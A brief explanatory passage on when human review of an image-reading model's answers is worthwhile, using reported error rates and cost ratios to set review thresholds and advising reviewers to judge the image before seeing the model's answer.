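Rosenfeld and colleagues' results imply error rates of 12% for visually stable answers and 44% for the others. If avoiding a mistake is worth five reviews, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%, so only the unstable answers need it. If avoiding a mistake is worth a thousand reviews, as it might be for a missed tumour, the threshold is 0.1%, and a person should check every answer. Reviewers miss some errors, and may miss more if they see the model's answer first, so for high-stakes decisions they should judge the image before seeing that answer.
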